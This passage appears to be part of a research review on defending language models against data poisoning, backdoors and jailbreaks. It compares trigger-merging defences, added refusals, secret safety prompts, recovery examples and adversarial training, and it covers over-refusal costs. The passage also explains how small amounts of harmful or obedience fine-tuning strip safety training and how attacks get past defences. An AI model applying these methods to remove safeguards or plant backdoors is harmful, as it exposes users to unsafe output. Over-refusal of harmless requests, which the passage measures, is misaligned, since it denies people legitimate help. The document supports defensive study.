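| Defender's triggers | Rare word | Sentence structure | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 43.6% | 95.9% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
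| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

With one trigger, the defence made the structural backdoor much stronger. With six, it strengthened three of the four backdoors, and the rare-word trigger went from hardly working to working most of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that using too many triggers trains the model to respond specially to anything odd.

Having the defender's triggers produce random words also mattered. When they produced ordinary sentences instead, attack success rates on Llama-2-7B ranged from 10.6% to 80.3%, and clean accuracy fell to between 16.1% and 39.0%.

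Kim and Lee could compare settings because they knew the attacker's triggers. A real defender doesn't know them and might strengthen the backdoor without noticing. The test with the ordinary phrase is reassuring because the settings were already fixed, but it covers only one phrase and one model. Kim and Lee did not test an adaptive attack or establish what happens when several attackers poison the same data.

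### Implanting backdoors in a compromised model

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Locphylax, a method for a defender who has downloaded a poisoned model. The defender needs the model's weights and some clean training data, but not the poisoned dataset.

The defender first fine-tunes the model on clean examples and on examples with two triggers of their own. Both triggers lead to the same neutral reply, "What can I say". An extra term in the training loss acts on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent an input inside the model. It pulls the final-layer states for the two triggers towards each other:

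total loss = injection loss + α × clustering loss

The injection loss is the ordinary loss on all these examples. The weight α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude, so if the injection loss starts at 2.3 and the clustering loss at 450, α is 0.01. This stage therefore changes the training as well as the data. The clustering loss can't act directly on the attacker's trigger because the defender doesn't know it.

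Next, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples and on ordinary counterexamples, which pair the defender's own triggers with correct answers. Lin and colleagues expect the counterexamples to restore correct answers for the attacker's trigger as well, because the first stage should have made the model give the neutral reply to that trigger too.

In the main test, the backdoor made three models begin their answers about film reviews with "Aha". The table shows the attack success rate averaged over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph). It includes *Fine-mixing* and PDB, an earlier classifier method that P2P adapts to generated text.

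| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| PDB | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| *Fine-mixing* | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Locphylax kept accuracy on the reviews at about 94% to 96%, and the average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed from 63.4% to 63.7%. It also kept attack success rates at or below 8.25% when the attacker had edited the weights directly or poisoned human feedback.

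A structural trigger was harder to remove. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was still 23.1% after Locphylax, compared with 41.2% with a defence applied while the model was in use. MB-Defense did much better against such triggers, but the two papers used different models, tasks and amounts of poisoned data.

Lin and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, in which the model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. This tested whether the defence works when the harmful text comes late in the reply. Locphylax reduced the attack's success rate from 96.2% to 0% on Mistral and from 100% to 0% on Qwen, but the attack involved only 26 examples, and clean fine-tuning alone reduced the rate on Qwen to 7.7%. The attack was not adaptive in the sense used here, because the attacker did not try to stop the backdoor from merging with the defender's.

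### Evidence that unknown backdoors join known ones

Gao and colleagues' method counters the attacker's trigger directly, so it works only if the defender has guessed that trigger correctly. MB-Defense and Locphylax rely on the effect of training against one trigger carrying over to another. In the earlier calculation, 750 counterexamples with the wrong trigger would do nothing if none of the effect carried over. If each had a tenth of its normal effect, they would count as 75, and the poison's share would fall only from 100% to 77%.

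Between the merging and breaking stages, Kim and Lee looked for a shared response. They measured how each trigger shifted the final-layer hidden state, then found the two main directions of the shift caused by the attacker's trigger. On average, these directions accounted for 30% of the shift caused by the defender's trigger in the insult tests and 38% in the refusal tests. Random directions would account for 0.1% or less.

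That baseline is too easy to beat, because any strange addition to a request might move the hidden state in a similar direction. A better comparison in the same paper replaces the attacker's trigger with another nonsense word or sentence that is harmless, or with a plain paraphrase. The table shows the share of each shift that lies in the attacker's two directions.

| Attacker's trigger | Insults: defender's trigger | Insults: harmless change | Refusals: defender's trigger | Refusals: harmless change |
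|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 43% | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| Inserted sentence | 24% | 26% | 38% | 35% |
| Sentence structure | 29% | 16% | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-4o's style | 22% | 17% | 28% | 13% |

For the rare word and the inserted sentence, the harmless change did about as well as the defender's trigger, so the overlap is not good evidence of a shared backdoor. The results for structure and style are more persuasive, although the harmless change there was a paraphrase. The defender's triggers were nonsense words, so a nonsense word that nobody had used as a trigger would have been a stricter test.

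The models' replies provide more direct evidence. Kim and Lee trained Qwen3-8B to refuse when it saw the attacker's trigger and to produce random words when it saw the defender's triggers. The defender's triggers sometimes caused refusals, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced random words. Neither pairing was in the training data, so the responses had partly merged.

The first stage also seems necessary for some triggers. When Kim and Lee put each of their triggers in only 0.1% of the training data instead of 1%, the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B after both stages was 83.0% for the structural trigger and 42.2% for the inserted sentence. At 1%, the rates were 0% and 0.5%. But the rates for the rare word and GPT-4o's style fell to 0% and 0.5% even at 0.1%, so merging may matter little for those two.

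Lin and colleagues' main visual evidence is a set of two-dimensional plots of hidden states. The attacker's and defender's triggers follow different patterns in the middle layers but form one cluster in the final layer, where the model prepares its output. The attacker's trigger often led to the defender's neutral reply as well, and inputs that produce the same reply would probably cluster in that layer anyway. The plots may therefore show the result of the carry-over rather than its cause. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the new reply overwriting the old one.

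In their other experiment, they disabled individual attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words affect the current one, by making each head weight those words evenly. Before the defender added new triggers, the attacker's backdoor in Qwen-2.5-7B was most sensitive to changes in layer 18. Afterwards, it was most sensitive in layer 4, like the defender's triggers. Disabling a single head in layer 4 then reduced attack success by about 94%, compared with about 40% for a head in layer 18 before the triggers were added. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the plots, but the defender's own backdoors weakened by only about 50%, so the mechanisms were not identical.

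There is good evidence that backdoors can merge in these models, but not that they always will. Most of the tests used inserted words and phrases as triggers, and the six-trigger result shows that a shared response can leave the attacker's backdoor stronger. An attacker who expected the defence might also find a trigger whose backdoor doesn't merge with the defender's.

### What happens to the defender's own triggers

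Adding a backdoor to remove an existing one could leave the model with both. Benign Backdoor Augmentation avoids this by pairing its triggers with correct answers from the start.

P2P deliberately keeps its benign trigger. Someone who discovers the trigger can do little harm with it, since it only produces a new label or a prefix. The larger risk is that someone uses the model without the trigger, for example after downloading the weights, and exposes the attacker's original backdoor. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers might build new kinds of attack on benign backdoors.

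MB-Defense and Locphylax both end by training the model to answer normally when an input contains the defender's triggers. Neither paper reports how often those triggers still work afterwards. The planned replies are harmless nonsense or a neutral sentence, but in Kim and Lee's merged model, the defender's triggers could also set off the attacker's refusals. If the breaking stage failed, anyone who knew the defender's triggers could activate the attacker's backdoor. Both papers print their triggers, so a defender should choose new ones and keep them secret. The defender should also test them after the last stage, checking for harmful replies as well as the planned ones.

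## Adding refusals and other safety examples

Counterexamples that contain a trigger can't help against poison that has none. Some triggerless poison weakens a model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, which affects every user. A defender can clean such examples by rewriting them before training, or leave them in the data and add examples of safe behaviour.

The defender here is usually a company that fine-tunes its models on data customers upload. The attacker may be a customer who wants a model without safeguards, or an outsider who has planted harmful examples in an innocent customer's data. In both cases, the company runs the training and can add its own safety examples. If it releases a model's weights, it loses that control, because a malicious customer can fine-tune the model without the safety examples.

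### How a few harmful examples undo refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a team led by Xiangyu Qi fine-tuned two chat models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. GPT-4 then scored the models' replies to 330 other harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate, the share of replies that scored 5, from 1.8% to 88.8%, and a hundred raised it to 91.8%. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples, which took only five updates to its weights, and to 80.0% with a hundred.

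The team got similar results from ten examples that contained no harmful content but trained the model to present itself as completely obedient. These examples raised the rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama. None of the moderation tools the team tried flagged the examples, so filtering would not have helped.

A second study, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), suggests that so little training is enough because the first few words of a reply largely determine whether it is harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The raw Llama-2 model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but to only 2.1% when the team started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot".

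The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest of the answer, given that opening)

Suppose the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, so the product is 0.0009. If fine-tuning raises only the first factor to 0.9, the product becomes 0.81. The team observed roughly this when they fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples. Its predictions changed most for the first few tokens, and the share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

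Larger models seem more vulnerable to poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend. In Halloran and Bhatt's tests of triggerless poison, harmful compliance also rose more in the larger Llama and Qwen models than in the smaller ones. If larger models simply learn more from each example, they should also learn more from each added refusal, so these results don't show that safety examples work less well in larger models.

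### Mixing in refusals

The simplest defence is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports how well this worked on GPT-3.5 against both attacks. The unsafe share in the table is the number of unsafe examples divided by the total number of unsafe examples and refusals.

| Unsafe examples | Refusals added | Unsafe share | Average harmfulness score | Harmfulness rate |
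|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 0 | 100% | 4.82 | 91.8% |
| 100 harmful answers | 10 | 91% | 4.03 | 72.1% |
| 100 harmful answers | 50 | 67% | 2.11 | 26.4% |
| 100 harmful answers | 100 | 50% | 2.00 | 23.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 0 | 100% | 4.67 | 87.3% |
| 10 obedience examples | 3 | 77% | 3.00 | 43.3% |
| 10 obedience examples | 5 | 67% | 3.06 | 40.0% |
| 10 obedience examples | 10 | 50% | 1.58 | 13.0% |

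Based on linear interpolation between the measured points, bringing the harmfulness rate down to 25% would take about 71 refusals for the 100 harmful answers and about 8 for the 10 obedience examples. Ten times as many unsafe examples therefore needed about nine times as many refusals. This is a rough estimate, because the two attacks used different kinds of data and different lengths of training.

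The pattern resembles the earlier calculation for dilution, in which only examples that compete directly with the poison reduce its effect. The model did better than that calculation predicts, with a harmfulness rate well below the unsafe share in every row with added refusals, probably because it already had a strong tendency to refuse before fine-tuning. The calculation also implies that the number of refusals to add should depend on the number of harmful examples, not on the size of the whole dataset. But the company doesn't know how many harmful examples there are, and an attacker who expects a fixed number of refusals can upload more harmful examples.

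Adding more refusals also brings diminishing returns. Going from 50 to 100 lowered the rate by only 3.4 points, leaving it far above the original 1.8%. The limit was clearer when the customer's data contained no attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on Alpaca, the set of ordinary requests and answers used in earlier tests, raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 250 refusals lowered the rate to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 lowered it only to 22.1%. Qi's team point out that the original model learned to refuse through human feedback, and that fine-tuning on refusals may not restore safety to the same level.

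Like other clean data, added refusals can make a backdoor harder to find. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without one. The model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% on those with it. The attacker supplied the refusals here, but a company that added them as a defence could produce the same result, and its model would then pass a safety test that it might otherwise have failed.

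### Refusals with a secret prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, tried to get more protection from fewer refusal examples. The company puts a secret prompt of 150 random tokens in front of each refusal example and leaves the customer's examples unchanged. Once the model is in use, the company adds the same prompt to every conversation. The prompt acts as a trigger for safe behaviour, much like the benign trigger in P2P. Harmful examples in the customer's data may strengthen the link between the prompt and safe behaviour, since harmful answers occur only without the prompt.

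The team added 11 refusals to 100 harmful examples, with and without the secret prompt. They also mixed the harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a useful task, either summarising chats or writing database queries. The table shows average harmfulness scores on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No defence | Plain refusals | Refusals with secret prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
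| GPT-3.5, harmful examples only | 1.25 | 4.86 | 4.55 | 1.73 |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful examples only | 1.11 | 4.68 | 2.49 | 1.22 |
| Llama-2-7B, with chat summaries | 1.11 | 3.92 | 1.97 | 1.39 |
| Llama-2-7B, with database queries | 1.11 | 3.56 | 1.73 | 1.27 |

Plain refusals barely worked on GPT-3.5, as in the earlier test with ten. The secret prompt worked much better on both models and reduced task performance only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer, chat summaries scored 0.48 without a defence, 0.47 with plain refusals and 0.46 with the secret prompt. The scores for database queries were 0.95, 0.92 and 0.91.

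The paper's main figure for GPT-3.5 is a 75% relative reduction in attack success compared with plain refusals, from 60.0% to 14.9%. The team counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The list includes the word "illegal", so a harmful reply containing that word could be counted as a refusal. The GPT-4 scores in the table are more reliable.

The secret prompt had to be present both in training and in use. Llama trained with the prompt had an attack success rate of 3.6% when the prompt was also present in use, but 26.2% when it was left out. Adding the prompt only in use, to a model trained with plain refusals, lowered the rate only from 34.9% to 33.1%. An attacker who learned the prompt could also include it in harmful training examples, which is one reason to use random tokens instead of a guessable phrase.

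The choice of refusals also mattered. The main test used one request from each of 11 categories of harm, drawn from the same benchmark as the test questions but not identical to any of them. When a language model wrote the requests instead, the attack success rate on Llama was 20.7%. A company may get less protection against kinds of harm it didn't anticipate.

### Answers that turn from harmful to safe

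Ordinary refusals train the model to begin safely, but not to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues addressed this with recovery examples, in which the answer begins harmfully and then abruptly turns into a refusal. For example, an assistant asked how to poison a dinner guest might start listing ingredients, then break off and decline to continue.

The safety examples came from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the response in the training example was only the refusal. Otherwise, it began with the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, followed by the refusal. The training loss covered only the refusal, so the model did not learn to produce the harmful part. The training data also included Alpaca requests with the original model's answers, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

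The loss was a weighted sum:

total loss = 0.2 × (loss on refusals) + 0.8 × (loss on ordinary answers)

The retraining made Llama-2-7B-Chat much less likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time, and the retrained model did so 4.5% of the time.

Resisting later fine-tuning is a harder test. The company would add the recovery examples before the customer's data arrived, so they would not compete with harmful examples in the same dataset. The table shows the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning. In the last two columns, the learning rate rose gradually over the first ten updates, a common practice called warm-up.

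| Later fine-tuning data | Original model | With recovery examples | Original model, warm-up | With recovery examples, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Obedience examples | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, trigger present | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |

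Recovery examples helped against harmful data, but the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time. They helped little against the backdoor, and not at all once both models had warm-up. Their effect looks largest for harmless data, where warm-up alone achieved nearly as much. Without warm-up, recovery examples changed scores on the useful tasks by less than one point.

Half the recovery data was plain refusals, and they may explain some of the benefit. A model trained on the same 256 refusals without any harmful openings would be a better comparison than the original model.

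Changing the training loss protected the model better than changing the data. Qi and colleagues penalised large changes to the model's original predictions for the first five tokens during fine-tuning. With warm-up, this cut the success rate of the attack using the 100 harmful answers from 88.9% to 4.6%, and of the backdoor attack from 90.9% to 10.9%. It also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 41.7% to 37.4%. Combining the penalty with recovery examples didn't give consistently better results.

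Later work has found other ways to make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages on pairs of better and worse answers. By its measure, this suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard method, and the effect continued well beyond the opening words. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful content can become easier to detect from a model's internal states as a harmful answer gets longer, if the developer inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of a reply. These findings concern models that have already begun a harmful answer. A model that resists harmful openings may still be vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, as the recovery examples showed.

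### Refusing harmless requests

Training on refusals can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. For example, a cooking assistant might refuse to explain how to butcher a chicken or set fire to a Christmas pudding.

If harmful requests are rare, even a small increase in refusals of harmless requests can outweigh the benefit of a defence. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, and a defence cuts the number of these the model answers from nine to one. If it also raises the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1% to 3%, it prevents eight harmful answers but causes about 200 more refusals of harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the eight answers would have been.

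Because every training example that contains the secret prompt ends in a refusal, a model could learn to refuse any request when the prompt is present. This did not happen in the tests by Wang and colleagues, where the models still answered general-knowledge questions and performed their tasks about as well as undefended ones. But those tasks, such as chat summaries and database queries, rarely sound dangerous, so the scores are weak evidence about over-refusal. After the team added 55 safety examples with the secret prompt to harmless task data, Llama answered 0.7% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 3.3% before any fine-tuning. The drop could reflect better judgement about harmful requests or a greater readiness to refuse in general.

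After Llama was trained on the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older model slightly less often (49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%). This comparison measures general helpfulness, so it could easily miss a problem confined to sensitive subjects. A more direct test would compare refusal rates before and after the defence on harmless requests that share words or subjects with harmful ones.

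A developer can add the same kind of request to the training data, paired with helpful answers. If the defence uses a secret prompt, some of these examples should contain it too, so that the prompt isn't always followed by a refusal.

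## Training on adversarial examples and its effect on robustness benchmarks

The safety examples described so far use harmful requests in plain wording. A model that refuses the plain version may still comply when a user rephrases the request or adds odd text to it. Adversarial training adds these altered requests to the training data, each paired with the answer the model should give.

### Finding inputs that the model gets wrong

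The simplest version is adversarial data augmentation. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, describe it for text classifiers:

1. An attack program alters examples that the model classifies correctly until the model gets them wrong, while trying to keep the right answer the same.
2. The defender adds the altered examples to the training data with their original labels.
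3. The defender trains a new model on the enlarged dataset.

If "a dul film" fools a classifier of film reviews, the defender adds "a dul film" with the label "negative". But the new model may fail on a different misspelling. The defender can therefore generate new examples throughout training, which is what people usually mean by adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as a minimum over a maximum:

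min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is an input and y is its correct answer. D is the distribution that the examples come from, and E is the average over D. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and L is the loss. The inner maximum finds the change that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

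Suppose S contains three misspellings of "dull", with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.3. The first round trains on the third misspelling and lowers its loss to 0.3. The second misspelling now has the highest loss, so the next round trains on that. With a fixed set of adversarial examples, the defender would have kept training on the third.

If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S will fool the model, but changes outside S still could. The worst-case loss is also hard to find. For images, a program can follow the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to raise the loss. Words can't change by tiny amounts, and the number of possible versions of a sentence grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. A sentence with ten replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 5¹⁰ versions, or nearly 9.8 million.

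### Accuracy on clean and attacked text

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 published attacks with tools for augmentation and adversarial training in one toolkit, so developers could run such experiments with a few lines of code. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) added a faster attack for generating training examples. Training on these examples made models more robust to several other attacks and made some more accurate on ordinary text.

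Si and colleagues tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, against PWWS and TextFooler, two attacks that replace words with synonyms. They also combined adversarial examples with mixup, blending the model's internal representations of pairs of examples. The table shows accuracy on clean and attacked text.

| Model, data and attack | Clean, no defence | Clean, adversarial examples | Clean, with mixup too | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarial examples | Attacked, with mixup too |
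|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short film reviews, PWWS | 91.3% | 90.1% | 91.5% | 14.8% | 27.2% | 38.8% |
| BERT, short film reviews, TextFooler | 91.3% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| RoBERTa, short film reviews, PWWS | 94.6% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 28.4% | 25.3% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa, long film reviews, TextFooler | 97.5% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 6.4% | 12.5% | 51.8% |
| RoBERTa, news topics, TextFooler | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.0% | 25.5% | 44.6% | 56.3% |

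Clean accuracy hardly changed, but adversarial examples alone gave only modest protection on film reviews and slightly weakened RoBERTa in one test. Adding mixup helped in every comparison, presumably because the blends cover some of the space between examples. The gains were uneven, though, and BERT reached only 4.5% accuracy on long reviews attacked with TextFooler, even with adversarial examples and mixup combined. The test setup also favoured the defence, because each model was trained on examples from the attack it later faced.

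A defender can clean a classifier's inputs instead of changing the classifier. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a separate model to rewrite adversarial inputs. On short film reviews, this model improved accuracy under attack by more than 4% over the best existing defence. It lowered clean accuracy by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for that defence. It also improved results on news topic classification without being retrained.

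### Gains that come from the test

For the table above, Si and colleagues generated new attacks against each model. Many earlier researchers had instead attacked one undefended model, saved the successful examples and tested every other model on them. To check that method, Si and colleagues retrained BERT and RoBERTa on the same data with a different random seed and no defence. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

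| Model and data | Original model | Retrained model, saved attacks | Retrained model, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short reviews | 5.7% | 45.4% | 3.5% |
| BERT, long reviews | 3.5% | 76.6% | 1.6% |
| RoBERTa, short reviews | 3.3% | 41.6% | 5.8% |
| RoBERTa, long reviews | 1.8% | 77.5% | 3.5% |

A model retrained with a different random seed did well against attacks saved from tests on the original model, because those attacks exploited quirks that the retrained model didn't share. Models trained on adversarial examples also did well against the saved attacks, but they did poorly against new ones.

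*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, a benchmark built from 14 attacks on five language tasks, which is also a fixed set. The researchers reduced the problem by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and keeping word-level examples only if they fooled all three. The benchmark was hard for other models too. ELECTRA-Large's average score fell from 93.16 on the ordinary tasks to 41.69 on AdvGLUE, and the robust training methods they tested also did poorly.

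A defender can raise a model's AdvGLUE score by training it on alterations similar to those in the benchmark, which includes examples from TextFooler and from a program that produces typos such as "fo01ish". A model trained on the output of those programs may learn the patterns they produce without becoming more robust to other kinds of alteration. A model can also score higher without training on adversarial examples. *IM-BERT* (2025) changed the model's architecture, used ordinary training and scored 8.3 points above BERT on AdvGLUE, matching or beating adversarial training methods.

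Building AdvGLUE also exposed a problem with training on adversarial examples. At least four out of five people agreed that the original label still applied for only about 10% of the automatically generated examples. In the rest, the attack had changed the meaning or made it unclear. A defender who adds such examples with their original labels, without checking them, may be adding many wrong labels to the training data.

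### Jailbreak prompts

For a chat model, the adversarial example is a harmful request in a form that gets past the model's safety training. *MixAT* (2025) sets out the usual training loss, which has three parts, each averaged over its examples:

loss = log P(ŷ | x̂) − log P(yₛ | x̂) − log P(y | x)

Here x̂ is the altered harmful request, ŷ is a harmful answer and yₛ is a safe one. The pair x and y is an ordinary request and its normal answer, and P is the probability the model assigns. Training makes the harmful answer less likely and the safe answer more likely, and the last term preserves ordinary behaviour.

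Finding effective adversarial prompts takes a lot of computation. R2D2, which trains a model on suffixes that a program optimises and adds to the end of requests, needs over 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that developers therefore turned to altering a request's embeddings instead of its words. This is much faster, but most altered embeddings don't match any real text. *MixAT* combines the two approaches by paraphrasing a request and then altering the embeddings of the paraphrase.

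*MixAT* tested several methods on Zephyr-7B with 40 harmful requests. The last column counts a request if any attack worked on it.

| Trained on | General knowledge (MMLU) | Harmless requests answered | Paraphrase attack success | Suffix attack success | Success of at least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 56.2% | 98.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 56.1% | 33.6% | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% |
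| Paraphrases | 56.4% | 94.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Altered embeddings | 54.8% | 50.8% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| *MixAT* | 55.8% | 74.0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| *MixAT* with suffixes | 55.9% | 56.4% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on suffixes stopped suffix attacks, but paraphrase attacks still worked 65% of the time. Training on paraphrases stopped paraphrase attacks but not suffix attacks. Either model would have seemed almost completely safe if tested only on the attack it was trained on.

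*MixAT* also reduced the success rate to 0% for two other attacks that refine a prompt over several attempts. Those attacks reword the request, so they resemble the paraphrases in *MixAT*'s training data. The suffix attack is a better test of protection against unfamiliar attacks. Training on one kind of attack can also make another more effective. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on paraphrases alone raised the success rate of AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, from 17.5% to 55.0%.

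Some of the protection may be over-refusal. The harmless requests in the table come from XSTest, a set of questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The R2D2 model answered only a third of them. *MixAT* lowered the share answered from 98.0% to 40.0% on Llama-3-8B, where it also defended well against attacks. MMLU scores barely changed on Zephyr, so a developer who relied on them would miss the drop in harmless requests answered.

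Generating the examples afresh clearly helped. When *MixAT* generated them all in advance from the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama. The main results give 15.0% instead of 12.5% for Zephyr, a difference of one request. With only 40 requests, small differences between results mean little. An attack that truly works 7% of the time would fail on all 40 in about one test out of 20.

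Later methods try to make better use of adversarial examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the examples the model handles worst. This may not help against types of attack missing from the training data. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, attributes the success of multi-message attacks partly to safety data that consists mainly of short, single exchanges.

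Recent commercial models show a similar split between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that fixed disguises almost never worked on three Anthropic models, while attacks that kept adjusting the prompt still succeeded. The test covered finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Comparisons between models also depend on how success is defined, which changed the ranking of seven models in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026).

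### Adversarial training against poisoned images

None of these tests involved poisoned training data. The main dispute over whether adversarial training also protects against poison concerns image classifiers.

There is a good argument that it should. Suppose an attacker slightly alters the training pictures to make the model less accurate in general, but leaves their labels correct. If x is the clean picture and xₚ the poisoned one, adversarial training searches for the worst change to xₚ. When the search covers changes at least as large as the attacker's, it includes the change that turns xₚ back into x, so:

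L(θ, x, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, xₚ + δ, y)

If training makes the right-hand side small, the loss on the clean picture must be small too. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) reports that adversarial training can bring a model trained on poisoned pictures close to the performance of one trained on clean pictures. However, *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) gives a case in which adversarial training cut accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 76.13% to 47.91% even without poison.

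Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* that the protection can fail. Their poison entangles the features that a model uses to tell classes apart. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.31%, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data, even though the defence was set to handle changes as large as the attacker's. The inequality still holds, but it is useful only if training can make the worst-case loss small, and entangled classes probably prevent that. Tao, Feng and colleagues also found that slightly altered training data could defeat adversarial training at its usual settings.

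In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) defended against poisoned data by poisoning some of the pictures in each training batch themselves, aiming to make the model misclassify the others. The model then trains on the whole batch with the correct labels. This prepares it for the effects of poison, whereas ordinary adversarial training prepares it for altered test inputs.

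The table shows results against an attack that makes the model mislabel one chosen picture. The defender retrained only the model's last layer, and each success rate comes from 20 trials.

| Defence | Poison success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, smaller changes | 5% | 77.80% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, larger changes | 5% | 58.98% |
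| Defender's own poison, 25% of each batch | 90% | 91.24% |
| Defender's own poison, 50% | 70% | 89.83% |
| Defender's own poison, 75% | 10% | 88.64% |
| Best filter | 0% | 92.09% |

Training on the defender's own poison worked about as well as ordinary adversarial training and reduced accuracy far less, but only when the poison made up most of each batch. The filter did even better, though the team had given it the exact number of poisoned pictures, which a real defender wouldn't know. When the whole model was trained from scratch, the new defence lowered the success rate of the Witches' Brew attack from 90% to 0%. Where possible, the attacker in these tests had prepared for the defence.

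The two papers tested different defences against different attacks, so their results are compatible. Wen and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training failed against entangled features, a kind of poison that lowers overall accuracy. Geiping and colleagues trained on poison they made themselves, and this worked against poison aimed at one picture or tied to a trigger (a backdoor). Neither result shows whether that paper's defence would stop the other paper's attack.

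Similarity between training and test data mattered here too. When Geiping and colleagues trained on pictures with patches of random noise, the success rate of a noisy trigger fell from 69.9% to 29.8%, but the rate for a Firefox logo trigger fell only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Pasting in pieces of other pictures, as CutMix does, reduced both rates to about 26%.

### Poisoned language models

The argument from images relies on correct labels, but the poison in a language model's training data is often in the answer. If the defender searches over small changes to a poisoned "velbrix" request, one of them removes the trigger. Training on that version would teach the model to advertise Pellow Salt in reply to ordinary requests, as would training on edits that break only the trigger.

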